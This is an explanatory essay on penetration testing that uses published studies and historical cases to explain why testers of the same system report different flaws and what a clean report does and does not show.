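# Variation between penetration testers and what a clean red-team report shows

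## What a penetration test is and what its report records

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system. The system's owner hires people to look for ways past its defences and report what they find, so that the owner can fix any weaknesses before a hostile outsider finds them. The system under attack, called the *target*, may be a website, an office network, a single program or, more recently, an AI model. A vulnerability, or security flaw, is any property of the target that lets someone do what the owner's rules forbid, such as reading another customer's invoices or taking control of the machine. Many flaws are mistakes in code, but others lie in the design, in a password that an administrator never changed, or in the routines of the staff.

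Owners buy these tests as evidence about their security. In *The Simulated Security Assessment Ecosystem*, Knowles, Baron and McGarr interviewed 54 people who sell, buy or oversee such tests in the United Kingdom, and observed that many organisational standards were making a test compulsory. Two testers of the same target tend to report different flaws, so a report's findings depend partly on who did the test. A report that lists no flaws is the hardest to interpret, because a weak search can miss flaws that a sound target wouldn't have.

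### What testers do, and the neighbouring kinds of test

Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, asked twelve professional testers how they work. When testing a web application, testers spend most of their effort checking permissions. The tester asks the client for an account in each group of users, logs in with one, and tries to open data that belongs to another. The tester also works through a checklist, runs small programs that each try one type of attack, and investigates anything that looks odd. For example, if typing a quotation mark into a search box produces a database error, the site may be passing visitors' input to the database as part of a command.

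An automated scanner lists the machines and services it can reach and compares them with a database of known flaws and common configuration mistakes. If a person then reviews the output and follows up on some of it, practitioners usually call the work a vulnerability assessment. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that an assessment takes one person two to four days, and that a penetration test takes one or two people five to ten days. Penetration testers often start with a scan too, but they then examine a narrower target in more depth. They have to do this with custom-written software, because no database contains flaws that nobody has published yet.

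In a source code review, which testers call white-box work, the reviewers read the program itself. In black-box work, testers know only what they may attack. Most of the interviewees wanted clients to give them more inside information because it saves time and can widen coverage. But full code reviews are rare because they cost too much.

In a red-team exercise, three or four people spend thirty days or more trying to reach one objective, such as a particular server. They work in secret so that the exercise also tests whether the defenders notice. Happe and Cito found that red teams do not try for broad coverage. A team that gets in by one route has no reason to catalogue the others. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid flaws they report. The owner does not decide in advance who will look or for how long.

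These labels are loosely defined. Knowles and colleagues describe a long argument among practitioners about how much manual work turns a scan into an assessment, and whether a test without exploitation counts as a penetration test. The number of testers, the days they spent and the access they had are a better guide to a report's worth than its label.

### The flaw hypothesis method

Much of a tester's work is guided guessing. In the 1970s, testers at System Development Corporation, an American software company, turned this guessing into a procedure they called the flaw hypothesis methodology. Richard Linde published an account of it in 1975. Weissman (1995), who originated the method, later described it at length for the US Navy in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*.

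A student project shows the steps of a penetration test. *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System* (Hebbard, Grosso and colleagues, 1980) describes how a class of twelve at the University of Michigan attacked the university's main computer system, with its operators' consent, during a one-semester course. None of them had formal experience of penetration work. They spent the first weeks studying the system through code listings and lectures from the staff who ran it. Then they wrote down guesses about where flaws might lie. They tested each guess with as little effort as they could, first by thinking it through, then by reading the code, and only if necessary by running a program on the live machine. When a guess proved right, they considered whether the flaw came from a more general mistake and searched for that mistake elsewhere.

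One flaw the students found was in certain system routines that ran with full privileges and stored their results at addresses the user's program supplied in a list. Before starting, a routine checked that every address lay in the user's own memory. But the list itself was also in the user's memory, so one address could point at another entry in the list. The students chose a routine that reads a line from a file and returns the line number and the line length. They arranged for the line number to overwrite the address meant for the line length. Because the routine had already checked the addresses, it then wrote the line length wherever the students wanted, including the protected area that held their own privileges. This let them take over the whole system. A number of other routines had the same flaw, whose general form is a gap between when a program checks a value and when it uses it.

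According to Weissman, in a larger professional effort, four people working for six months on a system of modest security typically write down about 1,000 guesses, check the 400 or so that rank highest for likelihood and potential damage, and confirm 50 to 100. The other 600 or so rank lower and go unchecked. Nobody has shown them to be wrong, but a list of confirmed flaws omits them.

When a test stops also depends on resources. Weissman lists several ways for a test to end, such as reaching a set number of flaws, but says that usually the money runs out first. He quotes a study of an IBM operating system whose flaws people had expected to be hard to find. Its testers confirmed more than twenty flaws in under ten working hours, continued to find about one per person per hour, and said that only the time available had limited the total. Their count therefore reflects their schedule much more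 than the number of flaws in the system.

### Where the guesses come from

Weissman ranks ten sources of good guesses. He puts past experience with similar systems first and plain coding errors last, because there is no logic to them. A test is therefore, he says, only as thorough as the team is talented, knowledgeable and diligent. Thirty years later, testers told Happe and Cito much the same. One looks for vulnerabilities "that I have seen and exploited before", and another looks for the errors he used to make himself as a C programmer. Happe and Cito caution that testers find flaws in the areas they attend to and may be missing many in the areas they habitually ignore.

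The best-documented early example is the US Air Force's evaluation of Multics, a time-sharing operating system that was among the most secure of its day. The Air Force wanted to put users with Secret and Top Secret clearances on one machine. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, had turned down a proposal to strengthen Multics because it considered the system secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it was not. Their report appeared in June 1974, and *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints it with a commentary.

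The testers had less than half of one person's working time, so they looked for only one flaw in each of three areas: hardware, software and operating procedures. They guessed at a weakness, confirmed it, practised the attack on a Multics machine at an Air Force laboratory, and then used it against the one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They succeeded in all three areas, using about 257 working hours and $1,560 of computer time. Among other things, they could impersonate any user, including the system administrator.

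One of the software flaws shows how much a guess can depend on the tester's background. Multics had originally locked a certain hardware register, and privileged code relied on the lock. After the system's release, its developers unlocked the register and began to search for all the code that had depended on it. Karger and Schell guessed that nobody could have completed such a search in so large a body of code. They were right, and they found the flaw in about half an hour. Both men had worked on Multics at MIT before the evaluation, and a tester who had never heard of the change would have had little reason to look there. Karger and Schell needed about 60 hours, more than a hundred times as long, to identify the hardware flaw, a rare sequence of instructions for which the processor skipped its access check.

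Karger and Schell also named areas they had not examined, including input and output and the administrative interfaces, and had no doubt that further flaws remained. They knew of one in the newer model of the machine because they had planted it to show that an attacker could corrupt software at its source. It was a harmless hidden entrance in the copy of Multics under development at MIT, and Honeywell distributed it to the Pentagon. They hinted at it in the 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication, when it produced an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

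The 1974 text concludes that a "tiger team", the period's name for a group of expert attackers, can show that vulnerabilities exist but cannot prove that there are none. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had made the same point about software a few years earlier, saying that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. Hebbard and colleagues went further, arguing that testers cannot even be sure of having found any given fraction of the flaws. UC Davis' *ECS 235A, Computer and Information Security* (2025) also teaches that testing cannot prove the absence of flaws. It warns that a mathematical proof can establish that a particular program or design is free of flaws, but realistically not that a whole computer system is, since someone may still configure it wrongly.

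### Detection probability

Dijkstra's remark applies equally to every search, but some searches are better than others, and comparing them requires a number. *Detection probability* is the chance that a given tester, with given tools and time, finds a given flaw that is present. It depends on the tester, the flaw and the effort, meaning the hours, attempts, computing or money that go into the search. The invented figures below describe three testers who each spend a week on the same online shop, which has four flaws.

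| Flaw in the shop | Tester A, web specialist | Tester B, network specialist | Tester C, former payments programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default password on the administrator's page | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Search box passes commands to the database | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Customers can open each other's invoices | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Two refund requests at the same instant both pay out | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

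Adding up a column gives the average number of flaws that tester will find: 2.4 for A, 1.4 for B and 2.2 for C. A and C would hand in reports of about the same length, although C is six times as likely to find the refund flaw. Results also vary by chance, since A will miss the default password in one week out of ten and find the refund flaw in one week out of ten. The shop's owner sees only the list from one week's work, not these probabilities.

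### What goes into the report

A test report lists *findings*, the flaws that the tester reports. A finding is *valid* if someone else, such as the client's engineers or a second tester, confirms it. A *false positive* is a reported flaw that doesn't exist. Scanners produce false positives, so Knowles and colleagues treat a manual check of a scanner's output as the least a provider should do. Human testers also have to interpret ambiguous signs. Happe and Cito describe a tester who expects the reply "access denied" but receives data that may or may not belong to the account in use. An error message may indicate a flaw, a filter working correctly, or a fault that no attacker could exploit.

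*Severity* is the amount of harm a flaw would allow. Weissman sorts flaws by the control they give an attacker, from total control of the system, through breaches of the security policy and denial of service to other users, down to harmless. Another class, which overlaps with these, covers flaws that depend on how a site has set up its system. These grades rate each flaw separately, but attackers can combine flaws. In one penetration Weissman recounts, the testers used three flaws, each harmless by itself, to gain complete control of the machine. A report that omits trivial findings may therefore omit parts of a serious one.

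A *null result* is a test in which the tester finds no flaw of the kind they looked for. A *clean report* documents a null result, usually for serious flaws only. If the shop repairs the first three flaws in the table and orders another week of testing, one flaw will still be open. Tester A will nevertheless hand in a clean report nine times out of ten, and tester C four times out of ten.

Clean reports have counted toward official security ratings for decades. Under the US Defense Department's 1983 criteria for trusted computer systems, a product could earn one of the higher ratings, B2 and above, only if testers found no flaws in its penetration test. Weissman, who wrote his guideline for these tests, noted that systems with such ratings were by definition flawless but still had flaws, though far fewer than other systems. A strengthened version of Multics received a B2 rating in 1985.

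## How much testers of the same target disagree

Measuring how much testers disagree requires having several of them test the same target. Owners rarely have a reason to pay for the same work more than once, so the evidence consists of a few experiments, some contests and one large government study. Disagreement varies widely among these sources, and much of that variation seems to depend on the kind of target.

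### Ten professionals on one university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, paid ten security professionals $2,000 each to attack the computer science networks of a large research university. The networks held about 8,000 machines and were in daily use. The university scanned them every month for known flaws and had strict rules for installing updates. Every tester received a virtual machine with the usual attack tools, an account with a student's permissions, and the same instructions, which were to test as they would for a client and to put severe flaws first. They had access for four days and worked for up to ten hours.

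The ten testers reported 71 findings. The researchers, working with the university's IT staff, accepted 69 and rejected one as a duplicate and one as not a flaw. False positives therefore explain almost none of the disagreement. The testers' *pool of findings*, meaning all the distinct valid flaws a group finds, was 49. Testers averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or 14% of the pool. The lowest count was 3, and the two highest were 13 each, or 27% of the pool.

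Two of the flaws were each found by most of the testers. Eight found that TinyPilot, a device for operating a computer's screen and keyboard through a web page, let anyone take control of certain Windows machines without a password. Six found a Dell server whose remote management controller still had its factory password. These two flaws account for 14 of the 69 valid findings. The other 47 flaws share the remaining 55, so at least 39 of them must have been found by only one tester each. *Overlap*, the set of flaws that two or more testers found, was therefore small. Two testers picked at random would have had little more than one finding in common on average, usually the TinyPilot flaw or the Dell password.

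All ten testers found at least one critical flaw, meaning one that gave them control of a system or an administrator's powers. If the university had hired any one of them, it would have learned that an attacker could break in, but not most of the ways to do so. Only one tester reported a web application that exposed users' login details through its database, and only that tester reported a mail server that would relay messages for strangers. A different tester was the only one to find leaked credentials for a server's management controller. The researchers rated all three flaws as critical, and neither of the testers with 13 findings reported any of them.

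These counts depend partly on how people write up what they find. One tester listed outdated software on three models of Dell controller as three findings, where someone else might have written one. Three testers reported that a directory service answered queries from anyone, but one rated the problem informational, one medium and one high. The researchers graded it low in one report and critical in the other two, one of which mentioned access to the details of 27,000 users. Another tester saw a directory server in a scan, made a note to investigate it later and never went back. A flaw can therefore be missing from a report even though the tester saw a sign of it.

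The short schedule probably increased the disagreement, since testers with more time would presumably have found more of the flaws that others found. They had ten hours for 8,000 machines, or four and a half seconds per machine, while Lin and colleagues say that most commercial tests last one to two weeks. Conditions also differed slightly between testers. One of the two with 13 findings had studied the network's public side at length before receiving the virtual machine. A group of ten is too small for firm statistical conclusions. The percentages above overstate how much of the full set of flaws each tester found, because the pool contains only what these ten people found. An AI agent in the same study exploited an older Dell server that all of them had missed.

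### Ten student teams on copies of a smaller network

The Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition, an annual event for university students, gives each team its own sealed copy of an invented company's network. This avoids the changes that can occur in a live network while people are attacking it. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) analysed the reports and computer logs from the 2019 final, in which ten teams spent a weekend attacking a fictional bank with 28 target machines.

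The ten teams made 98 discoveries in total, covering 37 distinct flaws, and each team found between 4 and 18. The average team found about a quarter of the flaws, and the best team found just under half. All ten found a database that still had its factory password and a file server that let anyone in. Three noticed that the bank mishandled transfers from an account to itself. Sixteen flaws were each found by only one team, including a stock-trading service that passed users' input to its database as commands and a login session that still worked after logout.

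Agreement was higher here than on the university network. Two teams picked at random had about four findings in common, out of an average of nearly ten each, going by the counts Meyers and colleagues give. Higher agreement is to be expected, since the target had a few hundred times fewer machines and was attacked by teams rather than individuals. But students vary in training, and the organisers gave them none, so some of the spread may reflect inexperience. Meyers and colleagues also did not know how many flaws the organisers had planted, so each team's findings can again be compared only with the pool of findings from all the teams.

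### Tests with a known number of flaws

A pool of testers' findings leaves out any flaw they all missed, but an experimenter who plants the flaws can count those misses directly.

*Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* describes a small experiment in which seven freelancers tested the same login form. Its author built the form with two serious flaws and hired the testers from online marketplaces for between $20 and $400. All of them had overwhelmingly positive reviews. The first flaw involved a cookie, a short code that a browser sends back to a website to show who is logged in. The form issued an administrator's cookie even after a wrong password, but a typing error in the instruction made browsers ignore it. A tester who read the site's raw reply could set the cookie by hand and get in. The second flaw was that the form also sent back a scrambled database query with a password hidden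 in it, which a tester could work out by unscrambling the query. A string that testers routinely try on databases also happened to work.

Five of the seven testers found neither flaw. The $40 tester found only the second but misdiagnosed its cause, and the $400 tester found only the first, so the group made two of fourteen possible detections. Most of the reports consisted largely of output from automated scanners, which could not detect either flaw. Two freelancers believed they had broken into the machine, but they had logged in to a decoy set up to watch them.

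The $100 freelancer, who claimed over 20 years of experience, found neither flaw. The author says a penetration test usually costs from $1,000 to more than $100,000, so even the $400 tester charged well below the usual price. The experiment is good evidence that cheap tests with excellent reviews can miss serious flaws, but poor evidence about established firms. With roughly one tester at each price, it also cannot show how price affects quality.

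Reviewers also miss flaws when they can read the whole program. In an experiment published in 2013, thirty hired web developers each reviewed the code of a small web application by hand. It had seven known flaws of three common types, which let an attacker plant scripts in other people's pages, forge requests in a user's name, or send commands to the database. None of the thirty found all seven. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more that did not exist, so they may differ partly in how readily they report a suspicion. They were developers rather than professional testers, but they missed flaws even in a small application, so a target's size cannot be the only reason that people miss them.

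### Exercises and contests in which testers agree

Some comparisons show much less disagreement. In *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* (de Moor, 2024), XBOW's founder reports a trial comparing the company's AI penetration testing system with people. XBOW had several testing firms write 104 new exercises, each with a hidden piece of text, called a flag, that a tester could reach only by exploiting the exercise's flaw. Five professionals of differing seniority, hired from leading firms, then had 40 hours to solve as many as they could.

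The most senior tester solved 85% of the exercises (about 88), the next most senior solved 59%, and all five together solved 87.5% (91). The other four therefore solved only three of the sixteen exercises that the most senior tester missed. If the next most senior tester had had an independent 59% chance at each of those sixteen, that tester alone would have solved about nine, so those exercises must have been hard for everybody.

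De Moor had a commercial interest in the comparison. The company's system alone also solved 85% of the exercises, so a small gain from adding people makes the system look better. But the exercises had a clear criterion for success, and a small gain is plausible for tasks of this kind.

Results from hacking contests are similar. *Probability of Zero-Day Co-Discovery at Scale*, an analysis by the security research company Cyentia, cites figures from eight contests held between 2013 and 2016. Teams found 228 flaws in total, and more than one team found 171 of them, or 75%. The figures come second-hand from a 2017 post, and Cyentia's author is not entirely sure of having read them correctly. The contests also varied greatly in size, and a flaw is more likely to have a second finder when more teams are looking. The author also warns that setting several teams on one target may inflate the rate.

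Repeated discovery is much rarer when no organiser points everyone at the same program. Cyentia quotes *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of flaws that someone had found and kept secret from the software's maker. Other people independently found a median of 5.76% of these flaws within a year and 0.87% within 90 days. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), which covers more than 2,600 flaws, puts the rate above the 1% to 9% of earlier estimates. These studies don't measure the same thing as overlap in a commissioned test, since nobody knows how many people were examining a given program or how hard they looked. They do suggest that the contest format accounts for much of the 75% figure from the contests.

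### When findings nest and when they scatter

In XBOW's trial the findings came close to *nesting*, where a weaker tester's list lies inside a stronger tester's. On the university network they mostly *scattered*, so each list contained flaws the others lacked. If findings nest, an owner can hire the best tester and get nearly everything the group would have found, but if they scatter, even the best tester misses most of what the group would find.

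| Source | Testers | Target | Distinct flaws found or exercises solved | Best tester's share of these | Flaws with more than one finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 10 professionals | Live network, about 8,000 machines | 49 | 27% | At most 10 (20%) |
| Meyers and colleagues | 10 student teams | Copies of a network, 28 target machines | 37 | 49% | 21 (57%) |
| *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* | 7 freelancers | One login form | 2 | 50% | None |
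| De Moor | 5 professionals | 104 separate exercises | 91 | 97% | Not given |
| Cyentia | Teams at eight contests | Contest targets | 228 | Not given | 171 (75%) |

The target's size explains part of this pattern. Ten testers who each have time to examine only a small fraction of a large network will examine different parts of it, so their lists of findings will differ even if they are equally skilled. If the target is small, each tester can examine most of it.

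The form of the task also affects how much testers disagree. In an exercise, testers know that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, and the flag confirms success. This removes most of the work of deciding where to look and whether an odd response means anything, which is much of the work in a real test. The task that remains is largely exploitation, and it is fairly easy to rank people by their skill at it and problems by their difficulty. The login form was tiny, but its testers did not know that it contained two flaws and had no flag to confirm success, and their results still varied widely.

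Incentives may also make testers' choices more alike. A contest rewards every team for the same flaws. A tester on a flat fee can follow personal interests, although Lin and colleagues told their ten testers to put severe flaws first, which must have narrowed their choices. None of these comparisons varied the rewards while keeping the target fixed, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Nesting and scattering can occur in the same test. In both network studies, the flaws that most testers found were easy ones, such as factory passwords and services that required no password. Most of the other flaws in each pool had only one or two finders. So if two testers both report a factory password, the owner has little reason to think their lists would agree on harder flaws.

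### Separate firms on the same system

The people in these experiments mostly worked alone, but a system's owner usually hires a firm. The best-documented case of separate organisations testing the same systems is a study of voting machines that Ohio's secretary of state, Jennifer Brunner, commissioned in 2007. Brunner (2007), in *Project EVEREST*, calls the design "parallel independent testing". A commercial security firm attacked the state's three makes of voting system without seeing their source code. University teams, which had the code, examined the same systems and also tried to break in.

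The two sides put in very different amounts of work. The firm tested the system made by Election Systems & Software (ES&S) from 5 to 16 November, according to its technical report, MicroSolved (2007). *Security Evaluation of ES&S Voting Machines and Election Management System*, by Aviv, Cerný and colleagues, describes the University of Pennsylvania's part, in which seven people had ten weeks to analyse nearly 670,000 lines of code. They could not read it all, so they concentrated on the parts they thought most likely to contain flaws, such as the encryption and the handling of input.

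The firm and the academics both concluded that all three makes had serious security failures, and some of their findings on ES&S overlapped. Both found tamper seals that were easy to defeat. Both found that someone in the voting booth could reach the connection to the printer that kept the paper record of votes. Both concluded that malicious code on a memory card or similar device could spread from a polling place to the computers that counted the county's votes.

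The firm's and the academics' findings differed in many details. In Brunner's summary, only the firm's findings include a way to compromise the machine that marks paper ballots for disabled voters, and counting errors by the central ballot scanner when it read malformed files. Only the academics' findings include a way to readjust a touchscreen so that it recorded votes for the wrong candidate, which took about a minute and looked much like ordinary voting. Aviv and colleagues also found that the voting terminals recognised an undocumented type of access device that bypassed every password check, and that a voter with a handheld computer and a small magnet could secretly delete all the votes stored on a touchscreen machine.

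As on the university network, the testers agreed that an attacker could get in but gave partly different accounts of how. The Ohio study cannot show how much of the difference came from the testers, because one side had the source code and several times as many days. Not all the tests were independent of earlier ones, either. Premier had let the academics read the unredacted reports of a review in California, and in Premier's system they found the problems that previous reviews had reported, along with serious new ones.

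Such comparisons are expensive. The whole Ohio study, which also covered matters such as performance and election procedures, cost $1.9 million, according to the trade publication Government Technology. No published experiment seems to have given several established firms the same target, access and number of days. XBOW's five testers came from various firms, but the trial compared them as individuals. A firm can put two people on a job, have a colleague check the report and require a house checklist, any of which might narrow the differences. For now, an owner who wants to know how much two reputable firms' reports would differ has to extrapolate mainly from individuals and student teams.

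## Why testers find different flaws

A flaw gets into a report only if the tester examines the part of the target that contains it, recognises that something is wrong, and confirms the problem well enough to write it up. The detection probability is the product of the chances of these three steps, each given that the previous steps succeeded. Suppose a tester of the online shop has a 50% chance of examining the refund page, an 80% chance of noticing the fault there and a 90% chance of confirming it in the time left. The detection probability is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%. Another tester could have the same probability by always examining the page but seldom noticing the fault. More time might let the first tester reach the page, but it would do little for the second.

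The testers on the university network differed in knowledge, habits, tools and luck at once, so their results can't show how much each mattered. Researchers have separated the causes mainly in smaller experiments, often with developers reading code instead of professionals attacking a live system. The effects probably run in the same direction in commercial tests, but their sizes may differ.

### Knowledge

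Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *Hackers vs. Testers*, interviewed 25 people who look for security flaws, some of them software testers inside companies and others independent hackers working with permission. Both groups described much the same process of learning about the program, exploring it, and recognising vulnerabilities. Their results differed largely because their experience had taught them different things about systems and types of flaw.

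Knowledge affects where testers look as well as what they recognise. Happe and Cito's interviewees were immediately suspicious of certain features, such as file uploads, and certain programming languages, especially PHP. Some knew a repeat client's usual problems, and some started extra research because the target reminded them of an attack they had just read about. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) compares this way of working to pattern-matching. For example, a tester who sees an office network using an outdated, unsigned form of Windows login will assume the whole network follows the bad practices of ten years ago. The tester then tries attacks from that period, such as logging in with the scrambled form of a password instead of the password itself.

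Shared assumptions can also lead all testers to miss the same flaws. One of Happe and Cito's interviewees said that nobody hunts for unknown flaws when testing Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts on an office network. Testers look for known flaws and bad settings instead. If so, any tester would have almost no chance of finding an unknown flaw in the server software.

An experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gives some idea of how much knowledge matters, which interviews can't measure. They asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review about 140 lines of new code for managing employees' holidays. Each person was randomly assigned one of two versions, each with one security flaw caused by not checking what the user typed. In one version, the program pasted the user's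 text into a database command, a textbook flaw called SQL injection. In the other, an employee could buy a negative number of extra days off, and the company would owe the employee money.

Of the 80 reviewers who received the textbook flaw, an SQL injection, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who received the negative-number flaw, only 14 (21%) found it. The odds of finding the flaw (the chance of finding it divided by the chance of missing it) were about seven times higher for the SQL injection. The two groups probably put in similar effort, since 49% and 56% found an ordinary programming error the researchers had added to both versions. Many reviewers who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice, or that they had seen it before.

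This experiment varied the flaw rather than the reviewer's knowledge, though, so the textbook flaw may simply have been easier to see. A statistical model that controlled for the type of flaw gives better evidence about the reviewers. In it, people who reviewed code more often, and people who said they thought about vulnerabilities when writing code, were more likely to find the flaw they had been given. These are correlations, and these reviewers may differ from others in many other ways.

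### Attention

A person can know about a kind of flaw and still miss it while thinking about something else. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, and most of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. The warning helped much less with the negative-number flaw. Only 7 of the 52 who had missed it found it on the second look. In total, 60 of the 146 participants missed their flaw in both reviews.

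Everyone who got a second look also got a warning, so some of the 20 late finds may have come from the extra reading rather than the warning. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), a later experiment, avoided this problem by giving different people different instructions from the start. All 150 participants reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. The code had two flaws. It copied users' personal details into a log file if the database failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, a scrambling method that attackers can now break.

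The researchers asked one group to review the code and another to look for security problems. They also gave two other groups the security instruction and a checklist. The general checklist had 22 questions, two of which pointed to the flaws, and the tailored one had seven, all relevant to the code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
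| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Look for security problems, with general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Look for security problems, with tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking reviewers to look for security problems therefore had a very large effect. With the instruction alone, the probability of detection across both flaws rose from 12% to 54%, so reviewers were a little over four times as likely to find a vulnerability. Braz and colleagues describe them as eight times more likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. Neither checklist made a statistically significant further difference, although the study could have missed a modest one with groups of this size.

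The participants' explanations suggest why the checklists helped so little. Some had found the flaws before consulting the list. Others read the relevant question but didn't know enough to answer it, including one who had thought during the review that MD5 was a good choice. A checklist can direct a reviewer to the right line of code, but the reviewer still has to recognise the flaw. The only person in the uninstructed group who found the log flaw worked at a bank that regularly emailed its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs.

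Professional testers already look for security problems, so reminding them to do so would not quadruple their findings. But they still have to divide their attention among many kinds of problem. Happe and Cito note that testers who find one flaw in an area pay more attention to that area and often find several more. This makes them more likely to detect flaws near the first one and presumably less likely to detect flaws elsewhere, because they have less time left to look there. Testers can also stop searching early because they have settled on a wrong answer. In the 2021 experiment, eight of the explanations for missing the negative-number flaw were that the reviewer had mistaken the ordinary programming error for the vulnerability.

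### Method

Some methods cannot reveal certain flaws, however skilled and attentive the tester is. A tester who can only send requests to a website usually cannot see how it stores passwords, while someone reading the code can. A code reviewer may not read the ready-made components that a program relies on, but an attack on the running program also tests those components.

Finifter and Wagner (2011), in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, compared manual code review with automated testing on nine versions of a small web application. Nine professional teams had 30 hours each to build a version. Finifter reviewed the code of all nine using the flaw hypothesis method and confirmed each suspected flaw by exploiting it. The researchers then ran Burp Suite, a widely used commercial tool that attacks websites automatically, against each version and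 checked its results by hand.

The manual review found 71 flaws and the tool found 39. Only 19 flaws appeared on both lists, so there were 91 in all. Eighteen of the shared flaws were in a single program, whose programmers had done nothing to stop visitors from planting scripts in its pages. In the other eight programs, the reviewer found 41 flaws and the tool found 18, with just one in common.

The two methods were good at different things. The reviewer found every case of weak password storage, careless handling of login sessions and missing protection against forged requests, while the tool found none of these. The reviewer was also better at finding ways around the login and permission checks, and scripts that the site saves and later shows to other users. The tool found more SQL injections and more scripts that the site sends straight back in its reply. The difference between the two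 kinds of script makes sense, because a tool can try many inputs and check each reply immediately, but a saved script may only appear later, on another page.

Finifter and Wagner also examined the 20 flaws that the tool had found and the reviewer had missed. Eight resembled flaws he had found in the same program, so he evidently knew what to look for and overlooked them. Another eight were in code he had not read, which belonged to the ready-made frameworks the teams had built on. He had found nothing similar to the remaining four in the same program, and he may not have known how to find them. Lack of knowledge can therefore explain at most four of the 20 misses. These 20 are not a fair sample of everything he missed, because they include only flaws that an automated tool can find.

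*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger comparison, of four techniques on OpenMRS. Clinics in several countries use this medical records system, which has nearly four million lines of code. In exploratory testing, 62 graduate students each spent three hours attacking the system however they liked. In systematic testing, students and researchers wrote 131 test cases from a published security standard and followed them step by step. The researchers also ran two automated attack tools against the system and two code scanners on its source code. The hourly rates in the table are averages from student teams' own records of their time.

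| Technique | Distinct flaws | More severe flaws | Flaws no other technique found | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated attack tools | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Code scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Each technique found flaws that the others missed. The scanners found by far the most, but more than four-fifths of their findings were less severe, and the other techniques together found only one of the 823. Exploratory testing found the largest number of severe flaws, 100 of which were places where a user could plant a script. Systematic testing found few flaws, but it found at least one in each of the nine categories of web weakness that the study covered, while each of the other techniques found flaws in seven.

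These totals do not compare the techniques at equal effort, since 62 people did the exploratory testing. The ranking by speed has also varied between studies. When Austin and Williams compared the same techniques in 2011, and again with colleagues in 2013, on three smaller medical records systems, exploratory testing was the slowest every time. On one system, six people spent a combined 30 hours and found eight flaws, while an automated attack tool found 71 flaws an hour. On another, a single tester spent 15 hours and found none.

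Elder and colleagues suspect that much of this reversal comes from how flaws were counted. In their own study, attack tools raised 787 correct alerts from only 23 distinct flaws, and the earlier studies seem to have counted each alert as a flaw. The low overlap between techniques is more dependable than any ranking of them, because Finifter and Wagner found the same on a much smaller target.

### Tools

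Two testers who use the same method may still find different flaws because they run different software. In Elder and colleagues' study, two scanners read the same code and found 598 and 235 flaws, with only ten in common. One scanner found all 58 of the flaws that let an attacker inject commands or scripts, and the other found none of them. The study's two attack tools found 12 and 13 flaws, with two in common.

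Automated tools disagree so much partly because each one applies its own rules. The two attack tools had rules for 33 and 44 types of weakness, but only nine types were covered by both. A tool with no rule for a flaw has almost no chance of finding it, and running the tool again will not help. Practitioners know this, and according to Happe and Cito, they often run several tools for the same job and merge the results by hand.

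Using more tools takes more time. One of the two attack tools raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false, and somebody had to sort through them. Happe and Cito's interviewees said that setting up a tool can take too long to be worthwhile on a short assignment. A tool can therefore make a tester more likely to find the flaws its rules cover but less likely to find others, because it uses up hours the tester would have spent on them.

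In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 testers, paired them by experience, and randomly assigned one person in each pair to work with an AI coding assistant and the other to work without any AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack identical copies of a network, so access to the assistant was the only planned difference between the groups.

Testers with the assistant reported more valid findings, on more machines, and more of them got into the internal part of the network, but the highest individual score went to someone working without it. The assistant also tended to make its users' attack paths converge. Testers who follow the same path will usually come across the same flaws and miss the same ones. Yu and colleagues observed this convergence in the paths testers took, which is weaker evidence of overlap than a count of shared findings would be. If most testers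 come to rely on a few similar assistants, each may find more, but a second tester may add fewer new findings.

### Time and chance

More time lets a tester examine more of the target and investigate more unusual behavior. When time is short, testers abandon work they know how to do. Happe and Cito interviewed testers of industrial control systems, who often have to work out an undocumented communication protocol before they can attack it, and frequently give up because the assignment ends first.

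Comparing people who spent different amounts of time is a poor way to measure this effect. On the university network, Lin and colleagues found no correlation between testers' active hours and their success. Finifter's reading speed ranged from 302 to 1,605 lines an hour across the nine programs, and he did not find more flaws in those he read more slowly. In the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who took longer were more likely to find the log flaw, but the effect for the MD5 flaw was not statistically significant. A slow tester may be thorough or stuck, and a program that takes little time to read may be simple. These differences can hide the effect of an extra hour on any one tester.

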